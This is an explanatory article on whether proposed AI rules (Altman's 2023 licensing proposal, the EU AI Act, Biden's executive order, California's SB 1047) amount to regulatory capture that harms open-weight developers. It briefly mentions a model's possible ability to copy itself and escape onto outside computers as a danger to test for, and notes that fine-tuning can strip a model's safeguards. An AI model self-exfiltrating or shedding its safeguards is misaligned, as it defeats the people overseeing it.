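# r/MachineLearning and the dispute over AI regulation and regulatory capture

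## The forum, the four proposals and the record of the discussion

r/MachineLearning is a forum on Reddit, a discussion site that its users divide by subject into boards called subreddits. Researchers, engineers and students go there to pick apart new papers, show their projects and argue about the news of the field. It already had more than two million subscribers when OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. Much everyday work in machine learning relies on open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and modify (people often call them "open source", loosely). So practitioners had something to lose when governments turned to the most capable AI systems in 2023. Some of them suspected that the frontier labs, the companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind that train those systems, were using safety arguments to win rules that would shut out open-source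 competitors.

This account is based on the proposals, the Senate testimony and two academic studies of Reddit. It does not draw on r/MachineLearning's threads, so it cannot show what most of the forum's users believed.

### Regulatory capture

Regulatory capture is the process by which a regulated industry influences rules or regulators to favor its own interests over the public's. The economist George Stigler gave the classic account in 1971, concluding that industries generally acquire regulation and that it is "designed and operated primarily for" their benefit. The law professor Gregory Dickinson quotes Stigler in *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) and gives the usual explanation. A regulated firm has much more at stake in the wording of a rule than any one member of the public, so the firm argues its case while most of the public doesn't take part. Regulators of new technology also tend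 to know less about it than the companies do, so they have to rely on the companies for information.

An established firm may want strict rules if it can afford to comply and newcomers can't. A licence application that takes a legal department six months is a barrier to entry for a small company but only a nuisance to a large one. A firm may also want weak rules, or strict-looking rules that nobody enforces, so that it can carry on as before. Both are regulatory capture, but they call for nearly opposite remedies. People worried about exclusion want lighter duties or exemptions for small developers, while people worried about leniency want a tougher, better-funded regulator. The phrase "regulatory capture" can refer to either problem, but in the dispute over open models it usually means exclusion.

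### Sam Altman's licensing proposal

On 16 May 2023 Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, testified before a subcommittee of the US Senate Judiciary Committee. He appeared with Christina Montgomery, IBM's chief privacy and trust officer, and Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor at New York University and a persistent critic of the AI industry. According to the rush transcript in Hendrix's *Transcript* (2023), Senator Dick Durbin said he could not recall large companies ever coming to "plead with us to regulate them".

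In his written statement, *Testimony before the U.S. Senate* (2023), Altman suggested that the government consider "licensing or registration requirements" for developing and releasing models above some threshold of capability. Registration is fairly mild, but he went further at the hearing. When Senator John Kennedy asked for specific reforms, Altman proposed a new agency that would license "any effort above a certain scale of capabilities" and could take the licence away. He also proposed audits by independent experts and safety standards that would include tests for dangerous capabilities, such as a model's ability to copy itself and escape onto outside computers.

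Altman told Senator Jon Ossoff that the easiest way to decide which models the scheme covered would be to set a threshold for the computation used in training, which regulators would have to adjust as algorithms improved. He preferred a test based on what a model can do, though he thought it would be harder to write. He offered two examples offhand: the ability to manipulate people's beliefs or behaviour, and the ability to help create novel biological agents. He told Senator Mazie Hirono that he wanted the scheme for later systems, as the field moved toward artificial general intelligence, and not for the models of 2023.

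Altman said several times that he wanted to spare small developers. He told Senator Peter Welch that the pressure should fall on OpenAI, Google and the few others in the lead, and that the law should not slow down startups, independent researchers or open-source work. When Welch asked what could go wrong with a new agency, Altman's answer included a burden that "a company like us could handle, but a smaller one couldn't". So Altman himself, under oath, described the risk that regulation would shut out smaller companies, in the same session in which he asked for licences. But he also said that smaller developers would "still need" to comply with some things, since a small model can do great harm. He never specified which things, and there was no draft text to check his assurance against.

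Marcus then used the words "regulatory capture". He combined the two dangers, describing a scheme that amounts to "greenwashing", in which nothing really changes except that the paperwork keeps out "the little players". He still wanted a cabinet-level agency and a safety review before wide release, like the one for drugs. The subcommittee's chairman, Richard Blumenthal, worried that a regulator would be too weak. He told the witnesses that if an agency lacked resources and scientific expertise, "you guys will run circles around 'em".

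The industry was divided too. Montgomery argued for regulating particular uses of AI rather than the technology itself. When Senator Lindsey Graham asked whether there should be a new agency, she said she didn't think so, and on licences she said only "some of them potentially, yes".

Blumenthal and Senator Josh Hawley put a licensing regime into a legislative framework that September. Congress has never enacted one.

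### The EU AI Act

The European Commission proposed its AI Act in 2021, before most people had heard of large language models. During the negotiations, the Council and the European Parliament added a separate chapter of rules for general-purpose AI models, which include those behind ChatGPT and its rivals. The Act entered into force on 1 August 2024. It sorts AI systems by risk, from banned practices to "high-risk" uses such as hiring and law enforcement to spam filters, on which it imposes no duties.

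The provider of such a model must keep technical documentation for the authorities, give information to firms that build on the model, adopt a policy for complying with copyright law, and publish a summary of the content used in training. The current legal text, in the European Commission's *Article 53*, exempts providers from the first two duties if they release the model under a free and open-source licence. The licence must allow anyone to use, modify and distribute the model, and the provider must publish the weights and information on the model's architecture and use. A company that publishes its weights but restricts what people may do with them is not exempt from these duties.

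Providers of fully open models must still supply the copyright policy and the training summary. The European Commission's *General FAQ* adds that the exemption applies only if the model is not monetised, and that it also frees providers based outside the EU from appointing a representative there. More importantly, a provider loses the exemption altogether, however open the licence, if its model is classed as posing "systemic risk". The Act presumes this risk in any model trained with more than 10^25 floating-point operations (FLOP), the individual arithmetic steps in training, and the Commission can also designate a model below that line. The provider must then notify the Commission within two weeks, test the model (including by attacking it), assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. It may argue to the Commission that its model is less capable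 than its training compute suggests. These are duties to inform and take precautions, and none requires a licence of the kind Altman described.

For hobbyists and small firms that adapt someone else's model, the fine-tuning rule probably matters more. Fine-tuning means training an existing model further on new data. Under the Commission's non-binding guidelines, someone who does this becomes a provider only if the extra training uses more than a third of the original model's compute, and even then they have to document only their changes. Hardly any fine-tuning comes near that threshold. The guidelines also treat roughly 10^23 FLOP as the point at which a model that generates language or images counts as general-purpose.

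A separate open-source exemption covers AI systems, meaning finished applications rather than the models inside them. Cailean Osborne explained for Linux Foundation Europe in *What Open Source Developers Need to Know about the EU AI Act* (2025) that it does not apply if a system is high-risk, uses a banned practice, or must disclose its use of AI, as chatbots and image generators must. The exemption therefore does very little, because it covers only minimal-risk systems, which had no duties to begin with.

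The timetable has changed since Osborne wrote. An amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, took effect on 27 July 2026, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). It mainly delayed the rules for high-risk uses such as hiring, which now start on 2 December 2027, and those for AI inside regulated products, which now start on 2 August 2028, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*. The Omnibus also extended some of the lighter paperwork for small firms to companies with up to 749 employees. One reason for the delay was late technical standards. The European Parliament's *AI Act*, a briefing updated in October 2026, reports only one finished standard for high-risk systems.

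The dates for the general-purpose model rules did not change. The rules have applied since 2 August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them with fines since 2 August 2026. Providers of models that were on the market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply.

### The US executive order of October 2023

President Joe Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on 30 October 2023. An executive order directs federal agencies and cannot create a licensing system on its own, so this one relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the government demand information from industry. Companies training, or planning to train, the largest models had to tell the Commerce Department what they were doing, how they protected the model's weights from theft, and how the model had performed in red-team tests, in which people try to make a system misbehave. The companies did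 not have to ask permission, and the order did not give anyone the power to block a release on the basis of the reports.

The interim threshold was 10^26 operations, ten times the European figure, or 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. Owners of very large computing clusters also had to report those clusters.

The order told the Commerce Department to consult the public on the risks and benefits of models with "widely available" weights and to report to the president, but it did not restrict those models. The department's telecommunications agency, the NTIA, published the report in July 2024. Although safety concerns had prompted the inquiry, the NTIA advised against restricting open weights on the evidence then available. It recommended that the government develop the means to monitor the risks, and left open the option of restrictions if the evidence changed.

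In September 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a permanent rule requiring quarterly reports. It had not finished the rule when President Donald Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, the first day of his second term.

### California's SB 1047

Scott Wiener, a state senator from San Francisco, introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. The bill came closest of the four proposals to imposing enforceable safety duties on American developers. It changed considerably as it moved through the legislature.

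In the final version, a "covered model" was one whose training both used more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million, based on average cloud-computing prices. From 2027 a state agency could have changed the compute threshold, but the $100 million threshold would have stayed in the statute. The first draft had no cost threshold and also covered models that performed about as well as one above the compute threshold, which could have included cheaper models as training methods improved.

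Before training, the developer had to secure the model against theft, write a safety protocol and be able to carry out a "full shutdown". Before release, it had to assess whether the model could cause or enable a "critical harm", such as a weapon capable of mass casualties or an infrastructure cyberattack causing at least $500 million in damage. It could not release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of such a harm. Yearly outside audits would have begun in 2026. The state attorney general could sue, but developers did not need a licence.

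The shutdown duty particularly alarmed people who use open models, because a developer cannot shut down copies that other people have already downloaded. Amendments limited the duty to copies and derivatives that the developer controls. Responsibility for fine-tuned models was harder to settle. Someone who fine-tuned a covered model took over the developer's duties only after using at least 3 × 10^25 operations and spending more than $10 million. Otherwise, the fine-tuner had no duties under these provisions, but the original developer, even one that had published the model's weights, still had to take reasonable care that modified versions would not cause critical harm.

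Other amendments in August 2024 removed a proposed regulator, the Frontier Model Division, along with criminal penalties for lying to it. They also replaced a duty to give "reasonable assurance" of safety with the more familiar legal standard of "reasonable care", and narrowed the attorney general's power to seek penalties before any harm occurred.

The legislature passed the bill at the end of August, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024. He objected that it covered only the largest and most expensive models, when smaller, specialised ones might prove just as dangerous, and that it could give the public a false sense of security. His objection fits poorly with the fear that regulation would exclude small developers, since a law written to meet it might well have reached more of them. A narrower successor, SB 53, which mainly requires large developers to publish their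 safety practices, became law a year later.

### What research shows about Reddit

The closest thing to independent evidence of how Reddit's practitioners saw the dispute comes from another forum, r/LocalLLaMA, where people run open models on their own machines. For *Open AI in the Wild* (2026), Lee, Howison and colleagues collected 52,518 posts and 731,615 comments made there between March 2023 and January 2025. Software grouped the posts into 56 topics. The researchers kept the 23 topics relevant to their questions, selected the most-commented posts, and discarded those about closed models or hardware problems. One researcher then read the sample and coded it for recurring themes, and the team met regularly to discuss the coding. The paper gives the sample size as 134 posts and 2,270 comments in one place and as 124 posts and 14,813 comments in another.

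The study found that critics on the forum saw safety as, in the researchers' words, "a strategic front for regulatory capture", with the aim of monopolising data and centralising control. They singled out SB 1047's "kill switch" as incompatible with open distribution, a complaint that fits the early drafts of the bill better than the final version. Some thought that companies published weights partly to make future laws unenforceable. Members tended to play down the risk of misuse, arguing that bad actors will exist whatever the law does, and some predicted that restrictions would push people toward files from untrustworthy sources.

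This shows that the charge circulated among people who use open models, and roughly what it consisted of, but not how common it was. The method identifies kinds of opinion without measuring how many people hold them, and choosing the posts with the most comments probably favours threads where people were already arguing. The forum also attracts enthusiasts, and someone who has bought a graphics card to run open models at home has an obvious reason to dislike rules that might make those models scarce.

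A broader study has the opposite weakness, averaging fewer than ninety comments per forum. Researchers led by the computer scientist Jiebo Luo analysed 33,912 comments from 388 subreddits, written in roughly the six months after ChatGPT's release, and used ChatGPT among other tools to sort them by theme and sentiment. The University of Rochester's *Who is more polarized about AI* reports that comments on technology forums were more strongly positive or more strongly negative about AI than comments elsewhere, which leaned positive. Commenters on the technology forums welcomed the open-source culture around Meta's Llama models and worried about regulation, among other topics. However, the strength of their feelings about AI does not show whether they supported licensing.

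Neither study can show what r/MachineLearning users thought. Lee and colleagues studied r/LocalLLaMA, whose users probably overlap with r/MachineLearning's but have a much more direct interest in open weights. The university's summary of the Rochester study does not single out r/MachineLearning or give results for it, and the comments stop around the time of Altman's hearing, months before the executive order and more than a year before the SB 1047 veto. It is reasonable to guess that some r/MachineLearning users shared the suspicion found on r/LocalLLaMA, but finding out how many did, and how many argued against it, would require a study of the forum's own threads.

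## The charge that safety rules would protect the largest companies

Researchers found this suspicion on r/LocalLLaMA, and well-known advocates also argued it under their own names. Their argument is roughly that open-weight models threaten the frontier labs' business, because customers can run a free model instead of paying for a closed one. They add that licences and safety duties carry fixed costs that are about the same for small and large developers, but large developers can absorb them and can also afford to help write the rules. They conclude that the rules become a barrier to entry, whether or not the people who asked for them were sincere about safety.

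### The Google memo

Support for the claim about the labs' business came from inside Google. Luke Sernau, a senior software engineer there, argued in a memo that neither Google nor OpenAI had a "moat", the investors' term for a lasting advantage over competitors. He posted the memo on an internal system in early April 2023, and his colleagues shared it thousands of times, according to Love, Metz and Alba (2023), *‘We have no secret sauce’*. The consulting firm SemiAnalysis made it public on 4 May, and the full text is in Patel and Ahmad (2023), *Google "We Have No Moat, And Neither Does OpenAI"*.

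Sernau pointed to events since early March, when someone leaked the weights of LLaMA, a language model that Meta had been giving only to approved researchers. Within weeks hobbyists had it running on a laptop and, very slowly, on a Raspberry Pi, a small, cheap computer. Low-rank adaptation, a method of fine-tuning that trains a small set of extra numbers instead of the whole model, had cut the price of customising a popular model to about $100. Researchers at Berkeley asked people to compare ChatGPT with Koala, an open model that had cost $100 to train. More than half the time, people preferred Koala or had no preference. Sernau concluded that nobody would pay for a restricted model once a free one was about as good.

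Altman testified twelve days after the memo came out. A week later, Mike Masnick, who edits the technology blog Techdirt, connected the two events in *Sam Altman Wants The Government To Build Him A Moat*. He argued that if the labs had no moat of their own, a licensing law would give them one. He also disputed Senator Durbin's impression that it was unusual for companies to plead for regulation. Mark Zuckerberg had told senators in 2018 that he was open to more oversight of Facebook, and big companies often welcome rules once they start to worry about newcomers.

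The timing of Altman's proposal is weak evidence of his motive, although it made the proposal look self-serving. Sernau worked for Google, not OpenAI, and Patel and Ahmad wrote that they and other researchers they asked disagreed with him. He advised Google to cooperate with open-source developers and publish the weights of some small models, which is nearly the opposite of asking for licences. Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, provided stronger evidence in March 2023 when he explained why the company had stopped publishing its models. He said that safety was "not yet as salient a reason as the competitive side", according to *Bill Gurley rails against regulatory capture in AI* (Mollman, 2023). He also thought that open-sourcing would become plainly unwise as the models grew more powerful. OpenAI was therefore thinking about competition two months before the hearing, but keeping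 its own models private is different from asking the government to restrict other people's.

Open models do threaten the labs' business, but so far the threat looks more like pressure on prices than the rout Sernau predicted. By August 2026 Anthropic, which sells access to closed models, was taking in revenue at a rate of $65 billion a year, according to a Bloomberg report cited in Kahn's *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI’* (2026). Many customers will pay for a restricted model, at least while it is better than the free ones. But the industry analyst Nick Patience argues in *Patience on AI* (2026) that open models cap what the labs can charge. *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* (Hedlin, 2026) cites a July 2026 estimate by the UK's AI Security Institute that the leading open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by only four to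 seven months in cyber capabilities.

### Fixed costs and who can pay them

A fixed compliance cost is a heavier burden for a small developer than for a large one. Suppose a law requires everyone who develops a language model to write a safety plan, hire an outside auditor and keep lawyers on call, and that this costs $3 million a year. A large developer with annual sales of $6 billion would spend 0.05% of its revenue on compliance. A small developer with annual sales of $6 million would spend half its revenue and probably close. If the small developer would otherwise have grown and taken 1% of the large one's sales, the law costs the large developer $3 million a year and protects $60 million in annual sales. The large developer then has a reason to support the law even if it thinks the audits are useless.

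This holds only if both developers have to comply. If the law exempts the small one, only its large rival bears the cost, and the small developer gains the advantage.

Bill Gurley, a partner at the venture capital firm Benchmark, made the general argument at a conference in September 2023, where he got the audience to shout "Regulation is the friend of the incumbent!" He gave the example of Tropos Networks, a company Benchmark had invested in, whose equipment let cities offer free wi-fi downtown. Hundreds of mayors were interested. As Gurley told it, Verizon and Comcast then used lobbyists to push protective bills through the Pennsylvania legislature, and similar rules spread to other states. He thought something like this was starting in AI. He said the leading companies were meeting officials and disparaging open source "precisely because they know it's their biggest threat".

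The Tropos story shows that established companies can get laws passed against a competitor. It is a loose parallel, though, because Verizon and Comcast were not asking the government to supervise them, while Altman was at least asking for rules that would apply to OpenAI.

Clem Delangue, the chief executive of Hugging Face, which runs a leading website for sharing open models, tweeted that requiring a licence to train models would "further concentrate power in the hands of a few". Techdirt reproduces the tweet from another article, which adds that OpenAI had built its models without needing anyone's permission, so a licence introduced afterwards would bind newcomers at a stage OpenAI had already passed. This is only partly right, because Altman wanted the scheme for future systems, and OpenAI would have needed a licence for its next big model too. But it would have applied with a famous product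 and a stream of revenue.

The most detailed version of the argument about costs concerned SB 1047. Andrew Ng, a machine-learning researcher known for his online courses, analyzed a draft of the bill in Ng (2024), *California’s Proposed AI Safety Law Puts Developers at Risk*. Developers would have had to certify, under penalty of perjury, what critical harms their model might cause, even though leading researchers disagreed about what those harms were. Ng expected that some developers would hire expensive lawyers and others would not release their models. A jury might decide years later that precautions that had seemed sensible at the time were not "reasonable". Open-source contributors, who often have no revenue, could not pay for the "lobbyists, auditors, and lawyers" that the bill would make necessary.

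Ng also identified a body that companies could capture, the Frontier Model Division created by the draft. It had a five-member board and could set standards, charge developers fees and change the amount of computation at which fine-tuning came under its oversight. Companies that wanted to stifle open source could lobby the board for changes that raised the cost of compliance, long after the public had stopped paying attention. This argument is stronger than guesses about what Altman wanted because it rests on powers written into a bill. It became much weaker when the August 2024 amendments removed the division, though a state agency could still have changed the compute threshold.

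The critics also had money at stake. Marc Andreessen, another venture capitalist, warned in June 2023 of "a cartel of government-blessed AI vendors". Mollman points out that investors like Andreessen and Gurley may profit if their startups can challenge the leaders. Hugging Face needs open models to host. Neither the critics' argument nor Altman's is wrong merely because the critics or OpenAI could benefit.

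### Duties that a developer of open weights cannot meet

Another objection to these rules is technical and does not assume bad motives. A company that runs a model on its own servers can change it, switch it off or monitor how people use it. A developer who has published the weights cannot do any of this with other people's copies, and cannot recall them or prevent anyone from modifying them. If legislators write duties with hosted services in mind, the developer of an open model may be unable to comply, however much it spends.

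Both sides agree that developers lose control of model weights once they release them. The industry letter *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), published by Microsoft, defends open models but concedes that released weights are "beyond the original developer's control". Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, cites the same loss of control as a reason why open models are harder to keep safe, according to Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models*.

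The AI researcher Jeremy Howard built on this point in *What policy makers need to know about AI* (2024), proposing that the law regulate the deployment of AI models but not their release. He complained that SB 1047 used "release" and "deploy" without defining either, and he supplied definitions. Releasing a model means making its weights and code available to others, free or for money, while deploying it means running a system that uses them, whether for customers or inside the company. ChatGPT, for example, was a deployment of GPT-4o, a model OpenAI had not released.

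Howard reasoned that weights are a list of numbers that do nothing until someone runs them. A deployed system takes inputs and produces effects, so people can test it, monitor it and put a human in charge of its decisions. The weights alone are much harder to control, because fine-tuning can quickly change how a model behaves. His example was Qwen 2 72B, a Chinese model whose answers on Taiwan and Xinjiang followed the Communist Party's line. Other developers fine-tuned it for about 0.03% of the original training time, and the resulting model, Dolphin, described the mass detention of Uyghurs, which the original had called a lie. Most Western readers will see this as an improvement, but the same process could remove a safeguard against helping to build a weapon. Under the 25% threshold then proposed for fine-tuning, the original developer would have remained responsible for what the modified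 model did.

Howard concluded that if developers must show that a model is safe before releasing its weights, they cannot release a powerful model. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google would be little affected, since they mostly deployed their best models without releasing the weights. This adds to the economic argument by explaining why exempting small developers from a law does not help them if they build on a large model that Meta no longer dares to publish. They would have to pay a closed lab instead.

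Howard proposed changing "covered model" to "covered system" and adding up the training compute of all the models in each system. He wanted the rules to cover systems that a lab uses only internally. His scheme would do much more to control businesses that regulators can identify than to stop a criminal running a downloaded model at home. Howard admitted that another developer could always strip the safeguards out of open software. He relied mainly on existing laws against the harmful acts to deal with such criminals.

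He later added a note to the article saying that staff of a California legislative committee had told him the bill's definition of artificial intelligence was originally meant for systems and had been applied to models by mistake. That explanation suggests careless drafting more than a plot by the large labs. But Howard had warned in an earlier submission, *SB-1047 will stifle open-source AI and decrease safety*, that fees, audits and legal bills would concentrate power in established companies either way.

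Ng supported regulating applications of AI but thought it a basic mistake to regulate the underlying models. He would welcome a ban on non-consensual deepfake pornography, for example, along with standards for marking AI-generated content and more money for safety research. IBM's Christina Montgomery had told the Senate much the same at Altman's hearing, so this was not only the view of small developers.

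In August 2024 Mozilla, EleutherAI (a non-profit research group that publishes open models) and Hugging Face wrote to Senator Wiener with similar objections. They argued that nobody expects the maker of a word processor to guarantee that no one will type a ransom note on it, and that controlling what users do with an open model would damage their privacy. The comparison is imperfect, because the bill dealt with models that might help an attacker much more than a word processor helps a kidnapper. The three organisations did not accuse anyone of capture. They supported the bill's goals, praised its plan for public computing resources and called the likely damage "unintended harms".

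Hugging Face and EleutherAI had made a more concrete case in Europe in 2023, together with GitHub, Creative Commons, LAION and Open Future. Their paper, *Supporting Open Source and Open Science in the EU AI Act*, went through the duties that the European Parliament wanted to put on every "foundation model", a term for large models that people can adapt to many uses:

- Providers would need a quality management system. The signatories considered this the biggest obstacle, since it normally presupposes a finished product and staff who know the law.
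- They might have to hire independent auditors, although outside experts can already examine an open model more easily than a closed one.
- They would have to log the energy and other resources they used. Volunteers usually train on somebody else's machines, and only the owner can measure that accurately.
- They would have to keep documentation for ten years. EleutherAI itself had spent nearly three years as a group of volunteers with no legal existence, so it is unclear who would have kept the files.

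The signatories accepted documentation, data governance and risk assessment for all foundation models on the market, but wanted the heavier duties to apply only to models that were commercially deployed or above some threshold. The final Act has a broadly similar structure. Legislators could therefore largely answer their complaint by redrafting, which would be harder to do with a complaint about motives.

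### The charge in 2026

By 2026 the main target of the charge had changed from OpenAI to Anthropic. In October 2025 David Sacks, a technology investor who was then the White House's "AI czar", accused Anthropic of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" (Pietsch, 2025). On a podcast in March 2026, he objected that the company wanted a "permissioning regime", in which developers would need federal approval to release models or sell AI chips abroad. But he allowed that Anthropic's motive might be ideological rather than a wish to shut out competitors, according to the advocacy group blog MRC Free Speech America (2026).

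In June 2026 Anthropic proposed that the government should be able to block frontier models that failed independent safety tests. A month later the Chinese company Moonshot AI launched Kimi K3, which beat the best public models from Anthropic and OpenAI in blind tests of web-interface coding, at roughly 40% lower cost. Moonshot planned to publish the weights within days. Axios reported in *Kimi K3's performance bolsters Sacks' case against AI regulation* (2026) that Sacks, by then co-chairman of the president's council of science advisers, blamed "companies seeking regulatory capture" for part of the pressure for new controls. In August, after an investor had criticised Anthropic on a podcast that Sacks co-hosts, Amodei wrote on X that the company tries to design rules that favour smaller competitors. Kahn reported that, in the argument that followed, Sacks called the idea of an AI regulator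 "a DMV for AI", after the offices that license American drivers, and predicted long waits that would handicap the United States against China.

Sacks's complaint about a slow approval queue is in tension with his charge of regulatory capture. A slow queue would delay Anthropic's own models, perhaps before anyone else's, so it would be strange for Anthropic to ask for one. The charge holds only if delay would hurt smaller companies more. That is plausible, since a startup can run out of money while it waits, but the complaint about the queue does not establish it.

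Nathan Lambert, a researcher who has helped build fully open models, made a more careful case. In June 2026 he and Kevin Xu wrote in *Banning Open Source AI Would Be A Mistake* that new federal rules might restrict open source "inadvertently or intentionally". They saw open models as the only real check on a duopoly of Anthropic and OpenAI. Three weeks later, in *6 months to live for open models*, Lambert wrote about distillation, which means training one model on another's outputs. Anthropic had accused Chinese companies of doing this with its models and was urging the government to act. Lambert called this campaign "the definition of regulatory capture", arguing that every proposed remedy would remove Anthropic's competitors. He added that American startups build on Chinese open models and would lose them if the government cut off access.

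Even so, he granted that the campaign might have begun as "a genuine business concern". There is some reason to think it did. The White House later accused Moonshot of distilling an Anthropic model to make Kimi K3, and The Next Web observed that this gave Anthropic a direct commercial injury to complain of. Lambert also overstated Anthropic's position when he wrote that it was "effectively" asking for a ban on nearly all Chinese open models. Amodei wrote later that month, on Anthropic's website, that the company had never advocated banning open weights. Masnick was unpersuaded and argued in *Anthropic Says It’s Against A Ban On Open Weight Models* (2026) that the company wanted to ban whatever made open-weight models good.

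Lambert argued that open models could suffer even if no one schemed against them. In his account, officials would soon face an open model as capable as Anthropic's Mythos, which had alarmed them with its skill at hacking. They might block it out of fear, and rules made in fear are hard to undo. Any capability limit would then probably rise more slowly for open models than for closed ones. This is partly because closed models are easier to secure and partly because their owners lobby better, while open models, he wrote, have no "central economic champion".

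That last claim was soon out of date. Within two weeks, many companies, including Microsoft, Nvidia, Meta and Amazon, had signed the letter defending open weights, and OpenAI and Google signed a few days later. In an October lecture, *Open Language Models* (2026), Lambert himself listed commercial motives among the reasons people support open models. Investors want to protect the startups they own, and large companies want products that complement their own to become cheap.

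## The replies to the charge

Some defenders of the rules say that the labs' motives do not determine whether a rule is good, or point to supporters who had no lab to protect. Others deny that small developers would bear the costs. A few accept that some open models would disappear and argue that safety is worth the loss.

### Motive and merit

Shortly before Britain's AI summit in November 2023, Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, accused Altman, Amodei and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, of "massive corporate lobbying" to keep AI in the hands of a few companies. Hassabis replied that DeepMind was not seeking regulatory capture, according to NBC Chicago's *Google DeepMind boss hits back at Meta AI chief over 'fearmongering' claim*. He said that he worried about present harms such as deepfakes, about deliberate misuse, and about future systems that people might fail to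 control, and that he wanted to discuss rules before the danger was close.

Altman's denial proves little, because a company seeking capture would say the same. But the accusation doesn't show that the rules are bad either. A seat-belt manufacturer has a financial reason to support a seat-belt law, and seat belts still save lives. Whether a licensing scheme is a good idea depends on whether it would prevent disasters at a reasonable cost, not on whether OpenAI profits from it or Altman is sincere. LeCun more or less accepted this distinction between motives and merits when he wrote, in a post quoted by VentureBeat, that some tech leaders were "genuinely worried about existential risk" and that he thought they were wrong. Studying who profits from regulation can't resolve that disagreement about the danger.

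Motive matters more when outsiders have to take a company's word for something. Anyone can read a bill, but few can check a lab's report that its unreleased model could help someone build a weapon. Companies have a reason to exaggerate such findings if they would gain from restrictions, and to play them down if they are about to launch a product, so legislators should want someone else to repeat the tests. Yoshua Bengio, a deep-learning pioneer at the University of Montreal, drew this conclusion when he defended SB 1047 in *Yoshua Bengio*, an opinion piece that Senator Wiener's office helped to place: "We cannot let corporations grade their own homework" (Bengio, 2024). This was an odd argument for the bill, though, since he also praised it for leaving developers to assess their own risks.

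By July 2026 the heads of the three labs all wanted outsiders to test frontier models before release, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026). Amodei preferred a federal agency that could block a release, and Altman an international forum that would certify companies and countries. Hassabis proposed an industry-funded standards body modelled on FINRA, through which American stockbrokers regulate themselves under federal supervision. Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026) reported that he had spent months briefing the administration and the other lab leaders before he published the plan. Independent testing is the right way to avoid having to trust the labs, but testers who depend on the labs for money and expertise may not be very independent. Axios also pointed out that certification would be hardest for startups and open-source developers.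 The reply about motive therefore shows that a policy isn't bad just because OpenAI wants it, but it doesn't weaken the argument about costs.

### Supporters with no lab to protect

Andrew Ng told an Australian newspaper in 2023 that large technology companies were lying about some of AI's risks to shut down competition. Geoffrey Hinton, whose work on neural networks underlies most of modern AI, replied that he had left Google to speak freely about the threat, a fact that "does not fit this conspiracy theory", according to Business Insider.

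Hinton has since called it "a myth" that he had to leave Google to tell the truth, according to Storyboard18's *"Godfather of AI" Geoffrey Hinton slams Big Tech for downplaying existential risks*. Zhao, in *Hinton Tells Me That Maternal Instincts Are Key to Preventing AI Takeover*, quotes him as saying that he had always planned to retire at 75 and timed his departure so that he could talk openly to a reporter. This weakens the story of his departure, but his answer to Ng mostly holds because he was no longer working for a company that the rules might protect.

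In August 2024 Hinton and Bengio signed a letter supporting SB 1047 with Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, and Lawrence Lessig, a Harvard law professor. Lessig is hard to portray as an opponent of openness, because he founded Creative Commons, which had joined Hugging Face and EleutherAI in asking the EU for lighter duties on open source. *Letter to CA state leadership from Professors Bengio, Hinton, Lessig, & Russell* (2024) called the bill the "bare minimum". Under the bill, developers would not need a licence or anyone's permission to train or release a model, and they would not be strictly liable for a catastrophe, meaning liable even if they had been careful. Some investors dismissed the risks as science fiction, and the four replied that companies should then have no objection to being held accountable for them.

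Some supporters of the bill disagreed with their current or former employers. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson had just finished two years at OpenAI, which opposed the bill. His *In Support of SB 1047* states that he was never offered equity there. Employees of leading AI companies signed another statement of support, Axios reported in *Employees at top AI firms back California's AI bill* (2024). The signatories included the head of legal at Elon Musk's xAI.

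All this makes it implausible that the safety case is merely a commercial invention. However, LeCun told Hinton that he and Bengio were "inadvertently helping" companies that wanted to ban open research and protect their business. His argument is coherent, since a sincere scientist can help pass a law that mainly benefits Google. The supporters' independence is therefore weak evidence about who would gain.

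It doesn't show that they were right about the danger, either. Dean Ball, a policy researcher who opposed the bill, wrote in Hyperdimensional's *SB 1047 is Amended* that "Geoff Hinton says so" is a kind of evidence but nowhere near enough to make policy on. Independent experts were on the other side too. Reason cites students and faculty of the University of California, and researchers from more than twenty other institutions, who warned that the bill would discourage open releases.

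Supporters of SB 1047 replied that the bill's opponents were the ones with money at stake. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz accused Meta and Andreessen's firm, a16z, of leading a "deeply dishonest campaign" against it. Trade groups such as NetChoice and Chamber of Progress joined the coalition that asked for a veto in the R Street Institute's *Coalition Urges Governor Newsom To Consider Vetoing SB 1047*. Meta had its own reasons to like open models. Mark Zuckerberg said the company's earlier open-source projects had saved it billions of dollars.

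The counter-charge is fair, but it has the same defect as the original charge, because Meta's interests do not prove that SB 1047 was good.

### What SB 1047 asked of small developers

Altman had promised the Senate that regulation would spare small companies, but he had no bill to back up the promise. Defenders of SB 1047 cited the bill's text to argue that small developers would not pay the fixed costs at all.

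Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger, expected to dislike the bill. In Astral Codex Ten's *Asterisk/Zvi on California's AI Bill*, which discusses an early version, he concluded that only companies training giant models had to worry. Once Meta had tested and released such a model, other people could retrain or fine-tune it without further tests. He guessed that safety testing would add less than 1% to the cost of training. That would be under $3 million on a $300 million training run, which is enough to ruin a small company, but small companies don't train models that expensive. Alexander concluded that the bill was not the "moat for OpenAI" that people feared.

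Mowshowitz, in *Why Is Everyone Suddenly Furious About AI Regulation?*, made much the same case in May 2024. He conceded that regulation can contribute to moats, and that this bill might do so among the companies training frontier models. He also found that the early draft set no limit on further training of somebody else's model, so a developer could turn a weak model into a dangerous one while the original developer remained responsible. The August amendments addressed this flaw by adding the $10 million threshold for fine-tuning. By then many people misunderstood the bill. Officials could not lower its $100 million threshold, but Mowshowitz's *Guide to SB 1047* reported an informal survey in which only about a quarter of respondents were confident of this.

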